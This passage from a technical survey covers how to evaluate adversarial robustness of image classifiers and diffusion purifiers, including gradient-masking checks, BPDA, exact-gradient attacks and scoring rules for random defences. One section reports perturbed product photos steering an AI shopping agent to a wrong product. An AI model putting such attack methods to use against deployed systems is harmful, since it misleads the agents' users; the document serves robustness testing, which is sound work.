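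A targeted run changes the direction of the search as well as its starting point. An untargeted attack mostly lowers the correct class's score, while a targeted one raises the score of a chosen wrong class. The AutoAttack paper compared five untargeted restarts with one run for each of nine target classes, using the DLR loss for both. Targeting gave lower accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 12.5 points. On MNIST, targeting was usually slightly less effective. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, so on ImageNet the attack never aims at the other 990 wrong classes.

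### Checks for a finished attack

Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist for avoiding common evaluation mistakes. They warn that following it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation, and that a worthless defence could satisfy every item.

If an attack has run for enough steps, doubling them should not lower accuracy any further. With a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255, they expect gradient attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though one network needed a million. They also argue that short attacks are a poor model of a limited attacker, since almost anyone who can compute 100 steps can compute 1,000. Doubling the steps can show that an attack stopped too early, but not that it converged to a poor solution, as PGD did on the diverse ensemble after 250 steps. A network with zero gradients also passes this test.

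**Raising the budget** should eventually bring accuracy to zero. An attack that cannot use the gradient will often fail this test, but a random start can hide the problem. At a large budget, the starting noise alone makes a CIFAR-10 image unrecognisable, so accuracy falls towards 10%, the rate for random guessing, even if the gradient is useless. The evaluator should therefore check that accuracy reaches zero, not just 10%, or start the attack from the original image. The test also misses masking that affects only the area close to each image, as probably happened with the ensemble.

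Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks. If they do not, step size is the first thing to check. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting one image's loss at each step and reducing the step size if the attack repeatedly loses progress. Comparing the two kinds of attack does not reveal masking that defeats both, because iterative attacks still come out ahead.

**White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks**, because an attacker who knows the network can do everything that an attacker without that knowledge can. This is the most informative of the four checks for gradient masking, and Dong and colleagues' benchmark shows how it might have worked on a real case. On the same diverse ensemble, at 8/255, the strongest gradient attack left 12.2% accuracy, while a black-box attack that used only the output scores left 2.4%, which was a clear sign that the gradients were misleading.

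The check is less useful for random defences, because randomness interferes with black-box attacks as well. On a CIFAR-10 network that adds noise internally, Dong and colleagues' gradient attack left 23.5% accuracy, while the three score-based attacks left between 48.6% and 79.7%. The gradient attack was stronger, as expected, but this is little evidence that it was a good attack.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend a crude search without optimisation, which tries a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If this search finds an error that the main attack missed, the main attack can be improved.

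### Automated failure indicators

Pintor and colleagues replaced some of this judgement with six measurements taken from the attack itself:

| Warning sign | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | A component blocks the gradient | Use a simple stand-in for that component in the backward pass |
| The loss changes by 10% or more within a distance of 0.001 | A noisy or random loss | Average over many nearby points or runs |
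| The final point fails, but an earlier one succeeded | The code returns the last point | Keep the best point |
| The best loss still improved by 1% or more of its range in the last ten steps | The attack stopped too early | More steps or a larger step size |
| The example fools a substitute model but not the defended one | The attack ignored part of the defence | Attack the whole system |
| An attack with no budget limit fails | The search is stuck in a flat region | Change the loss |

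Pintor and colleagues found the third fault in the PGD implementations of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, four popular attack libraries.

They applied the remedies to defences whose original evaluations were known to be wrong, using 100 test images for each. The accuracy of defensive distillation fell from 95% to 1%. The accuracy of the largest-activations network, which had triggered four of the six warnings, fell from 67% to 9%, close to the 7.40% that Croce and colleagues reached with a different attack. A JPEG-compression defence had 74% accuracy against examples made for the unprotected network, and 78% of the images triggered the substitute-model warning. Its accuracy fell to 1% when the attack targeted the whole system.

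Pintor and colleagues point out that an attack may be weak even when no warning appears. Warnings can also be hard to interpret. When they tested six recent robust networks, the unlimited attack failed on each network for at least two of the ten images they checked. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, but that seems too strong for at least one of the networks. The best network from the group that built it led the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 in 2021, and a further attack lowered its robust accuracy only from AutoAttack's 66.58% to 66.56%. An attack that fails far from the image may still work well within 8/255.

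### Accuracy curves and smallest perturbations

Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the full curve of accuracy against the budget ε, because which of two defences is more accurate can depend on the budget. They compared Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with one trained by TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions. The TRADES network was more accurate under attack at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. This reversal may matter little in practice, since 0.15 is about 38 pixel levels, close to the amount of noise that makes CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

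Their data contain another reversal at more relevant budgets. The median smallest perturbation, an alternative to robust accuracy, is the budget at which the attack has broken half the images. Under the basic iterative method, it was 0.018 for the network with internal noise and 0.016 for a network trained for provable robustness at 2/255, so the noisy network was better by that measure. At 8/255, however, the noisy network kept 23.5% accuracy and the other kept 34.3%. The noisy network is more accurate on clean images, 86.1% against 66.3%, but loses that lead as the budget grows.

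Attacks such as FAB, which search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, produce the whole curve of accuracy against budget from one run, because the evaluator only has to count how many of the changes exceed each budget. PGD needs a separate run for each budget, or a binary search for each image.

These measures don't require choosing ε, but they still depend on the strength of the attack. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the Carlini-Wagner attack found a median ℓ2 distance of 3.24, while Brendel and colleagues' boundary-following attack found 1.15. Like measured robust accuracy, the smallest perturbation an attack finds is an upper bound on the true value.

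Brendel and colleagues also set the ℓ∞ budget ε separately for each network, so that the best attack left about 50% accuracy. Strong and weak attacks give almost the same result when accuracy is near zero or near its clean value, and differ more in between. On the MNIST network at ε = 0.33, PGD left 60.1% accuracy and their own attack left 49.1%. Choosing ε this way is useful for comparing attacks, but it cannot rank defences, because each one faces a different budget.

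### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Papers now usually report accuracy under AutoAttack at the RobustBench budgets as their main robustness figure. *NERO-Net* (2026), which searches for robust network designs, describes AutoAttack as the standout among attack-based evaluations, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) treats accuracy under it as the principal measure of robustness. Some papers also run PGD. *MemLoss* (2025) uses 40 steps of size 0.01 with five restarts at 8/255, then raises the steps and restarts to check for gradient masking and finds only a small further drop in accuracy. Adding steps and restarts to the same attack is weak evidence against gradient masking. The paper's AutoAttack result is better evidence because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

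PGD alone is still in use as well, and Durgule describes his version of it as a strong benchmark.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack at several budgets on 1,024 images, which gives part of the curve of accuracy against budget. It says AutoAttack checks convergence automatically, which is a common misunderstanding. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it runs, but it stops after a fixed number of steps even if the loss is still rising, so the evaluator still has to check convergence by doubling the steps.

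RobustBench does not accept classifiers with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation loop inside the prediction, because its developers know of no attack that works reliably on all of them without being tailored to each one. Most purifiers have random outputs, so their developers have to choose and defend their own attack settings.

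## Why PGD stalls against a purifier: wrong or missing gradients

Against a purified classifier f(g(x)), PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image as it was before purification. The chain rule splits this gradient into two factors:

∇ₓL = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), where u = g(x)

Here ∇ᵤL is the classifier's gradient at the purified image u, which takes one ordinary backward pass. J_g is the purifier's Jacobian, a table of how much each output value changes with each input value. For a diffusion purifier, multiplying by J_g takes so much memory that attackers have often left it out, approximated it or lost part of it in their code. PGD then follows a wrong direction and ends in a false plateau.

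### Attacks that ignore the purifier

A grey-box attack can usually fool a normally trained classifier f on every image within a few steps. More steps keep raising the loss of f, but the attack isn't optimized for changes that survive purification, so the accuracy of f(g(x)) can stay high however long it runs.

Wang and colleagues measured how much this overstates a purifier's robustness. On 500 ImageNet images at 4/255, PGD fooled an ordinary classifier every time. With DiffPure in front, the same attacked images caused errors 6.0% of the time, compared with 4.8% for unattacked images. They then ran PGD through a small diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps and tested the resulting images on DiffPure. These fooled the system 63.6% of the time, although the attack had used no gradients from DiffPure. The grey-box test had overstated DiffPure's robustness by at least 57 percentage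 points.

Lin and colleagues ran grey-box and adaptive attacks on their AI agent, which had to pick a product from five on a web-shop page. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64 of 255 levels, a much larger budget than usual. The adaptive attack started from the grey-box image and ran 60 more iterations through the defence. The table gives the agent's accuracy on 60 attacked pages:

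| Defence | Grey-box attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Diffusion, more noise in selected regions | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same, with more noise elsewhere too | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG lost about four fifths of its apparent robustness, falling from 40.0% to 8.3%. With only 60 pages, the 95% interval for the 8.3% runs from 1.7% to 16.7%, but even the upper end is far below 40.0%. The diffusion purifiers lost less, perhaps partly because they are harder to attack well, since the gradient has to pass through the denoiser and through fresh random noise at every iteration.

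Grey-box results also depend on what the attacker guesses about the defence. In a separate test at 8/255, on questions about text in photographs, JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy against a set of attacks that included images built to survive JPEG at qualities 60 to 95. Accuracy fell to 57.1% when Lin and colleagues added images built to survive qualities 10 to 95, although neither attacker optimised against the specific defence.

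### What a diffusion purifier computes

DiffPure works in two stages. Time t runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. The first stage jumps straight from the incoming image x_a to a chosen time t*:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

Here ε is random Gaussian noise (not the attacker's budget), and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues chose t* = 0.1. With a common noise schedule, this gives about 0.95·x_a + 0.32·ε. Diffusion models usually store pixel values between −1 and 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, about five times the attacker's budget of 8.

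The second stage removes the noise in small steps of length h:

x(t−h) = x(t) + ½β(t)h · [x(t) + 2s(x(t), t)] + √(β(t)h) · z

The function β(t) sets how fast noise enters or leaves, and z is fresh random noise. The network s estimates the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. DiffPure uses a step size of h = 0.001, so going from t* = 0.1 back to 0 takes 100 steps, each with one call to the network.

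Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of attacked and clean images keep getting closer as t increases and more noise is added. This supports the idea that noise washes out a perturbation. But the distributions still differ at t* = 0.1, and more noise would start to erase the object. The theorem therefore does not rule out an attacker who searches for the perturbations that survive best.

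That search needs the gradient through all 100 purification steps, which is a product of 100 Jacobians. Backpropagation needs the network's internal activations from every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Because the purifier is random, attackers usually average the gradient over several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). With 20 runs, one PGD step takes 2,000 network calls, and a 100-step attack on one image takes 200,000.

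### The identity stand-in

JPEG poses a simpler problem because its exact gradient is zero. It converts blocks of pixels into frequency coefficients and rounds them, and a rounding function is flat between its jumps. Suppose a purifier rounds each value to the nearest ten. Both 43 and 43.01 become 40, so the slope is zero and PGD never moves. But if the attacker adds 8 to 43, the output rises from 40 to 50, so the output does change with the input over distances as large as the attacker's budget.

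Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) makes use of this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) introduced it as a way to attack defences whose gradients are missing or wrong. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards and puts a differentiable stand-in in its place on the way back. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which replaces J_g with the identity matrix and turns the PGD step into:

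x_{i+1} = Π( x_i + α · sign ∇ᵤL(f(u), y) ), where u = g(x_i)

This differs from a grey-box attack only in that the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, so each step responds to what the purifier did to the previous one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* acknowledges that the gradient is imperfect but finds it good enough when averaged over many iterations. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) says the method requires g(x) to stay close to x, and lists JPEG and reduced colour depth among the defences the method defeats.

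A two-pixel example shows where the stand-in fails. Suppose the classifier's gradient at the purified image is 3 for the first pixel and −2 for the second. BPDA then raises the first pixel by ε and lowers the second by ε.

- **A mild filter** replaces each pixel with three quarters of itself plus a quarter of its neighbour. The purified pixels change by +ε/2 and −ε/2, and the loss rises by 2.5ε. The true gradient is (1.75, −0.75), which has the same signs, so BPDA takes the best possible step.
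- **A strong filter** replaces both pixels with their average. The two changes cancel and the loss does not rise at all. The true gradient is (0.5, 0.5), and raising both pixels would have raised the loss by ε.

Against the strong filter, BPDA makes no progress from the first step. The purified image never changes, so every later step computes the same gradient and pushes the pixels in the same useless directions until they reach the edge of the perturbation budget. Counting zero gradients would not reveal this failure because the gradient is nonzero, and doubling the number of steps would not reveal it either.

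Wang and colleagues explain BPDA's weakness against diffusion in similar terms. They found that filters and JPEG returned something close to the input when given a clean image, while diffusion purifiers changed the image's structure. A diffusion purifier behaves more like the strong filter. It suppresses whole patterns and lets others through, and an attacker cannot tell from the classifier's gradient at the purifier's output which input changes will get through. Each denoising step is close to the identity, but small effects multiply, so a pattern that shrinks by 3% per step has lost 95% of its strength after 100 steps.

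How well the identity approximates a purifier's Jacobian depends on whether the output changes in the same direction as the input, not just on whether the two are close. For example, a purifier could return nearly the same picture for every nearby input. Its output would be close to all of them, but the identity would be a very bad approximation of its Jacobian.

Wang and colleagues' attack results support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. BPDA fooled the system on 77.6% of images with a mean filter, 54.2% with JPEG and 15.8% with DiffPure. But the attack built all of these images by running the three-step diffusion purifier forwards, then tried them on each defence, so the higher success against the mean filter and JPEG may be partly because those defences are weaker. The most direct comparison is on DiffPure, where replacing BPDA's identity approximation with the three-step purifier's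 real gradient raised the success rate from 15.8% to 63.6%.

### A plateau that more steps could not break

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, used an earlier relative of DiffPure. Their purifier adds Gaussian noise to the image, follows a score network for a few steps without further randomness, and averages the classifier's output over ten such runs. It had 86.14% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The classifier alone had 95.80%, and 0.00% under PGD. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, later tested the same defence again. All the results are at 8/255:

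| Tested by | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | PGD on the classifier alone | 80.24% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Gradient-free attack (SPSA) | 80.80% |
| Yoon and colleagues | BPDA, 40 steps | 70.01% |
| Yoon and colleagues | BPDA, 100 steps | 69.71% |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | 66.91% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, exact gradients | 59.53% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, exact gradients | 33.48% |

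Raising BPDA from 40 to 100 steps lowered the purifier's robust accuracy by only 0.30 points, so an evaluator who checked convergence by adding steps would have accepted a figure of about 70%. BPDA had converged, but PGD with exact gradients broke about half of the images BPDA had failed to break. Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 steps and BPDA for 100, but the extra steps can hardly explain the 33-point gap, since BPDA had nearly stopped improving by 40 steps. The purifier takes at most eight steps, so computing exact gradients was practical from the start.

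In Yoon and colleagues' own tests without the initial noise, BPDA left 76.87% accuracy, while SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at many random nearby points, left only 47.6%. As with the diverse ensemble, the success of the gradient-free attack showed that the gradients were misleading. With the noise, SPSA left 80.80% and BPDA about 70%, so SPSA was no longer the stronger attack. Yoon and colleagues concluded that the noise made the defence stronger. It may have done so to some extent, but it also disrupts SPSA, and the lower accuracy under exact gradients shows that BPDA was still the wrong attack.

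### The adjoint method and DiffPure's first results

Nie and colleagues wanted the true gradient through DiffPure without the memory cost, so they used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation. The gradient then satisfies a differential equation of its own. The attacker starts from the purified image and the classifier's gradient there, and solves both equations together back to t*. The method doesn't need to store intermediate activations because it reconstructs each earlier image as it goes.

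In theory, the adjoint method gives the exact gradient. But a computer has to take steps of finite size, so the images it reconstructs drift away from those the purifier produced, and the gradient is computed at the wrong images. Suppose a process shrinks a number by 10% at every step. Reversing a step exactly requires dividing by 0.9, but a solver that uses only the current value adds 10% of it back, which multiplies it by 1.1. Each step and its reversal together multiply the number by 0.99, so after 100 steps forward and 100 back, a starting value of 1 comes back as 0.37.

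AutoAttack with adjoint gradients and 20 random runs per gradient left DiffPure with 70.64% accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, compared with a clean accuracy of 89.02%. BPDA left it with 81.40%, so the adjoint attack was stronger. Even under the adjoint attack, DiffPure beat the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size that used no extra data by more than five points. But BPDA is a weak baseline for attacks on diffusion purifiers, so beating it doesn't show that the adjoint attack is strong.

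### A shorter purifier for the attacker

Lee and Kim proposed a way to get a usable gradient with less computation. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones, so the attacker can build a surrogate, a copy of the purifier with fewer and larger steps, and backpropagate through it normally. The gradient is exact for the surrogate but approximate for the real purifier, which is still used for scoring.

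Lee and Kim used a surrogate with 20 denoising steps instead of 100 and ran 200 steps of PGD with 20 random runs per gradient. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the surrogate. Cruder surrogates gave accuracies of 50.12% with ten denoising steps and 62.93% with four. The defence was the same in each case, but its measured robustness rose as the attacker's gradient got worse.

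Accuracy fell further for other defences. A guided diffusion purifier, which pulls the denoised image back towards the input, had 75.59% accuracy under BPDA and 24.06% under a surrogate attack. The accuracy of DISCO, which uses a small network to predict the original colour of each pixel, fell from 47.18% under BPDA to 0.00% with exact gradients.

A wrong gradient can make a defense appear to raise accuracy when it lowers it. SODEF extends a classifier with a block that solves a differential equation. Without the block, the classifier had 53.69% accuracy under attack. With the block, accuracy was 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, an apparent gain of 4.1 points, but exact gradients reduced it to 49.28%, which is 4.4 points lower than without the block.

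Lee and Kim also found that PGD was stronger than AutoAttack on diffusion purifiers, and they therefore recommend it. On DiffPure, PGD left 46.84% accuracy and AutoAttack left 63.60%. They ran PGD for 200 steps and AutoAttack for 100, which may account for some of the difference. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) later compared the attacks using exact gradients and found almost no difference. AutoAttack's version of PGD left 42.75% and ordinary PGD left 41.76%.

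### Exact gradients by recomputing each step

Du and colleagues avoid the approximation altogether with gradient checkpointing, which trades time for memory:

1. Run the purifier forwards. At each step, keep the image and the random noise, and discard the network's activations.
2. Reload the last stored image, repeat that one step with the same noise, and keep the activations this time.
3. Compute the gradient through that step, discard the activations, and move back to the step before.

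The chain rule then gives the same gradient as ordinary backpropagation, and the graphics processor holds the activations of only one step at a time. The stored images take up little memory by comparison, about 2.5 megabytes for a hundred CIFAR-10 images and their noise. However, the attacker has to compute every step twice. Du and colleagues checked that their gradients matched those of ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million.

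The hardest case tested was an energy-based purifier, which cleans an image in 1,500 small steps. On a 16-gigabyte processor, ordinary backpropagation for a single CIFAR-10 image ran out of memory somewhere past 150 steps. Checkpointing used the same amount of memory regardless of the number of steps.

Du and colleagues then attacked DiffPure at 8/255 with four kinds of gradient. They used 100 PGD steps and 20 random runs per gradient, and scored each image both on a single purification and on the average of 50:

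| Gradient | One purification | 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 88.33% | 91.67% |
| BPDA with the identity | 80.39% | 86.08% |
| Surrogate | 50.39% | 50.59% |
| Exact, by checkpointing | 43.53% | 41.76% |

The results come from 510 test images, except for the adjoint row. The paper reports using 100 images for that row, but its percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of images out of 100. They would be consistent with 60 images.

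For one purification, BPDA gives DiffPure a robust accuracy of 80.39%, close to the 81.40% that Nie and colleagues measured and the 81.45% that Lee and Kim measured. All three figures are too high by almost 40 points. The adjoint results differ more, at 88.33% here and 74.38% for Lee and Kim. That gap is too large to be sampling noise alone, but it is unsurprising if the method depends on the solver's accuracy. The surrogate gives a result within about nine points of the exact gradient's and takes about four minutes per image, compared with 18 for checkpointing and 23 for the adjoint method.

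Checkpointing had a similar effect on other purifiers. With 50 purifications, a second diffusion purifier's accuracy fell from 76.47% under BPDA to 35.48% under checkpointing, and the energy-based purifier's fell from 49.80% to 6.08%. On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% accuracy for DiffPure in front of a ResNet-50 classifier, using only 100 images. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93%.

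### When the exact gradient is no better than the identity

The 6.08% for the energy-based purifier needs a qualification, because Du and colleagues did not measure it on the original defence. An energy-based purifier uses a network U that gives natural-looking images low energy, and moves the image downhill:

x_{k+1} = x_k − (η²/2) ∇U(x_k) + η z

The Jacobian of this step is the identity matrix minus η²/2 times the matrix of second derivatives of U. The original network uses leaky ReLU units, so it is piecewise linear. Inside each linear piece, the second derivatives are zero, so every step's Jacobian is exactly the identity matrix, and so is the product over 1,500 steps. The exact gradient for this purifier is therefore the same as BPDA's. The purifier's response to its input comes entirely from jumps in ∇U at the boundaries between pieces, which the gradient doesn't capture.

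Du and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the purifier with smooth units, whose second derivatives are not zero. BPDA left 53.5% accuracy on the original and 49.80% on the copy, so the two behave similarly under that attack. The 6.08% was measured on the copy, so it is a strong reason to doubt the original's 53.5% but does not measure the original's accuracy. A further test would be to run the original on the images that fool the copy.

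### Errors in the code

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in every earlier implementation of checkpointing they examined. In some cases the differential equation solver rounds the time values, so the recomputed step calls the network at a slightly different time from the original step. One attack, DiffHammer, was presented as using exact gradients, but its code in effect used a surrogate and implemented it incorrectly. Earlier attacks also averaged over too few random runs, which makes the gradient noisy.

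These faults raised DiffPure's measured accuracy under attack. In tests with a larger classifier, where an image counted as broken if any of ten purifications failed, DiffHammer's implementation of the full-gradient attack left 36.91% accuracy, while the corrected code of Kassis and colleagues left 17.19%. Part of the difference may come from the attack, because the earlier test used PGD and the corrected one used AutoAttack. Under the same scoring rule, plain BPDA, which replaces the purifier's gradient with the identity, left 32.81%, so the faulty "exact" gradient was no better than that approximation. Scored by majority vote over the ten purifications, BPDA left 72.27% and the corrected gradients left 39.45%, a gap close to the one Du and colleagues found with different code and a different classifier.

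An evaluator can check a gradient without reading the code by holding the purifier's random noise fixed and moving the image a very small distance along the gradient. The loss should rise by the amount the gradient predicts. This test would expose a rounding error or a missing term. It would not expose the problem with JPEG or the original energy-based purifier, because their exact gradients predict the effect of tiny changes correctly but that of larger changes badly.

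### A missing path in MimicDiffusion

MimicDiffusion, a purifier from 2024, starts from pure noise instead of from a noisy version of the input. The input x enters only as guidance. At each denoising step, the purifier measures a distance D between the current picture and the input, and moves the picture to reduce it. In simplified form:

next picture = denoised picture − c · ∇D(picture, x)

The input x appears only inside a gradient, so an attacker who wants to know how the output depends on x must differentiate that gradient. Automatic differentiation software does not do this by default. For example, if D is the squared difference between picture and input, then ∇D = 2(picture − x), and each step adds 2c·x to the picture. The true slope of that term with respect to x is 2c, but code that treats ∇D as a constant returns zero. Since no other path connects the input to the output, PGD receives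 no useful gradient.

MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% accuracy under adaptive attack on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient path, ran AutoAttack at 8/255 with 128 random runs per gradient, and measured 2.73%. However, they also changed the scoring rule to count an image as broken if any of 128 purifications led to an error, which is a severe test for a random defence. With a majority vote over the 128 purifications, accuracy was 25.78%. That is the fairer figure to compare with 92.67%, and it still implies that most of the reported robustness came from the broken gradient.

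Wang and colleagues reached a similar result on ImageNet images at 4/255 without using any gradient from MimicDiffusion. PGD on the classifier alone fooled the system defended by MimicDiffusion on 24.8% of images, while PGD through their own three-step diffusion purifier fooled it on 80.8%.

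## Random purifiers: how many samples the attack and the scoring need

Because a diffusion purifier is random, each attacked image has some probability of being misclassified on any one run, so the measured robust accuracy depends on how many runs the evaluator uses and how they are combined. The randomness also makes the attacker's gradient noisy. If PGD averages too few runs per gradient, it can stop improving while stronger attacks still exist, even when the code computes each run's gradient exactly.

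### How a noisy gradient flattens the attack curve

Suppose the gradient entry for one pixel value has mean m and standard deviation s across runs of the purifier. Averaging N runs with EOT keeps the mean and cuts the standard deviation to s/√N. If the noise is normally distributed, the averaged entry has the right sign with probability q = Φ(√N · m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

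Take m as one tenth of s, and a linear loss that rises as the pixel value increases. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255 from the original image, the value moves between nine positions, from 8 levels below its starting point to 8 above. The best position is the top one, but a noisy attack never settles there, because every wrong sign pulls the value back down. In the long run, each position is q/(1−q) times as likely as the one below it, which gives:

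| Runs per gradient | Steps in the right direction | Average position, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 26% |
| 10 | 62% | 65% |
| 20 | 67% | 77% |
| 64 | 79% | 91% |
| 128 | 87% | 96% |

If all pixel values behave like this one, the last column is also the share of the possible rise in loss that the attack achieves. With one run per gradient, the loss levels off at about a quarter of the rise a perfect gradient would achieve, and doubling the number of steps doesn't help. Shorter steps do help, because the noise averages out over many of them. With steps of 0.5/255 and one run per gradient, the attack reaches 65% of the budget but needs hundreds of steps.

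Kassis and colleagues measured this noise on DiffPure by computing the averaged gradient for one CIFAR-10 image 20 times at each value of N and comparing the repeats. The differences shrank quickly at first and levelled off at about 64 runs, while earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers had typically used 10 to 20. They recommend at least 64 runs when accuracy matters and treat ten as a workable minimum. One image is thin evidence for an exact threshold, but theory also predicts diminishing returns. Going from 10 runs to 64 cuts the error by a factor of 2.5, and going on to 128 cuts it by a further factor of only 1.4. On their hardware, one gradient took about 17 seconds with ten runs and 53 seconds with 128, so a 100-step attack with 128 runs takes about an hour and a half per image.

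### When the average is the wrong target

Averaging gradients over more runs does not always strengthen the attack. Suppose a purifier has two equally likely kinds of run. Raising a certain pixel value makes the classifier fail on the first kind, and lowering it makes the classifier fail on the second. The two gradients cancel when EOT averages them, so the attack leaves the pixel unchanged and the classifier never fails. Changing the pixel in either direction would make the classifier fail on half the runs.

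*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the gradient dilemma. Its attack looks for the largest group of runs that a single perturbation can break. At each step it estimates how likely each run is to belong to that group and weights the run's gradient accordingly. To save time, it first combines approximate gradients from all the runs, then passes the result back through the purifier for only one representative run. *DiffHammer* reports that the attack gets close to its best result within 10 to 30 steps.

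### Three scoring rules

After the attack, the evaluator runs the defence on the attacked image and has to turn the results into "correct" or "broken". There are three common rules. The first looks at a single run. Under worst-of-N scoring, the image is broken if any of N runs gives a wrong label. Under a majority vote, it is broken only if more than half of them do. The table shows how often an image counts as correct under each rule, with N = 10:

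| Failure probability per run | Single run | Worst of ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 82% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 62% |
| 80% | 20% | almost 0% | 3% |

A hundred images that each fail 20% of the time would therefore score about 80% on a single run, 11% under the worst-of-ten rule and 99% under the majority rule. A set in which 80 images never fail and 20 always do would score 80% under all three. The two defences get the same single-run score, but the gap between the worst-of-ten and majority scores shows how many images fail only some of the time.

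### DiffPure under each rule

Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 with corrected gradients. They used several scoring rules and two classifiers of different sizes:

| Classifier | Attack steps | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 10 | Single run on the final image | 48.05% |
| Smaller | 20 | Worst of 20 runs on the final image | 30.86% |
| Larger | 20 | Worst of 20 runs on the final image | 35.16% |
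| Larger | 100 | Worst of ten runs, at every step | 17.19% |
| Larger | 100 | Majority of ten runs | 39.45% |
| Larger | 100 | Majority of 128 runs | 47.72% |

The 48.05% and the 17.19% come from different classifiers and attacks of different lengths, so scoring alone does not explain the gap between them. The best comparison is between 17.19% and 39.45%, which share the same classifier, attack and number of runs. They differ by 57 of the 256 images, which received at least one wrong label but never a wrong majority.

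The 17.19% also reflects up to 1,000 runs per image, because the attack checks ten runs after each of its 100 steps and stops at the first wrong label. An image with a constant 1% chance of being mislabeled on each run would survive ten runs 90% of the time, but would survive 1,000 runs only about once in 23,000 tries. Some images may fail 1% of the time with no attack at all. Kassis and colleagues computed the corresponding clean accuracy, 89.06%, from a single run, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Scoring unmodified images with the same 1,000 runs would show how much of the drop is due to the attack.

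Chance does not explain everything, though. When Kassis and colleagues raised the number of runs (N) from 10 to 128, for both the gradient and the scoring, worst-of-N accuracy barely changed, going from 17.19% to 17.58%. They write that it declines consistently as N grows, but in their figures the whole drop, from 35.16%, comes between N = 1 and N = 10. The classifier seems to get the remaining images right on practically every run. Majority accuracy rose from 39.45% to 47.72% between N = 10 and N = 128, even though the attacker had better gradients, because a vote of 128 is less affected by chance.

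### DiffHammer's figures, before and after correction

Wang, Fu and colleagues had already used worst-of-ten scoring inside the attack loop, and reported that it brought the robustness of diffusion purifiers below 30%. Kassis and colleagues reran DiffHammer with their corrected gradients, next to a plain attack that weights all runs equally. They tested both on DiffPure and on the guided diffusion purifier:

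| Attack | DiffPure, worst of ten | DiffPure, majority | Guided, worst of ten | Guided, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, original code | 36.91% | – | 31.05% | – |
| DiffHammer, original code | 22.66% | – | 27.54% | – |
| Plain, corrected | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| DiffHammer, corrected | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

In the original code, DiffHammer beat the plain attack by 14 points on DiffPure. With corrected gradients, its lead fell to 7 points under worst-of-ten scoring and to 1.2 points, or three images, under a majority vote. Kassis and colleagues attribute the remaining worst-of-ten differences to random variation and conclude that selecting runs has no advantage.

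That conclusion may be too strong for DiffPure, where the 7 points amount to 18 images. The pattern is also roughly what one would expect, because DiffHammer concentrates on the runs that are easiest to break, which is what worst-of-ten scoring rewards. Under a majority vote, the attacker must break most runs, including the harder ones that DiffHammer gives less weight to. With that scoring, DiffHammer did almost 9 points worse than the plain attack on the guided purifier. An attack should therefore be optimized for the scoring rule used to evaluate it.

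### How much single-run scores vary

Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure three times on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images, with 20 runs per gradient, and scored each trial in two ways:

| Trial | Single run | Average of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33% | 55.00% |
| 2 | 56.67% | 56.67% |
| 3 | 58.33% | 58.33% |

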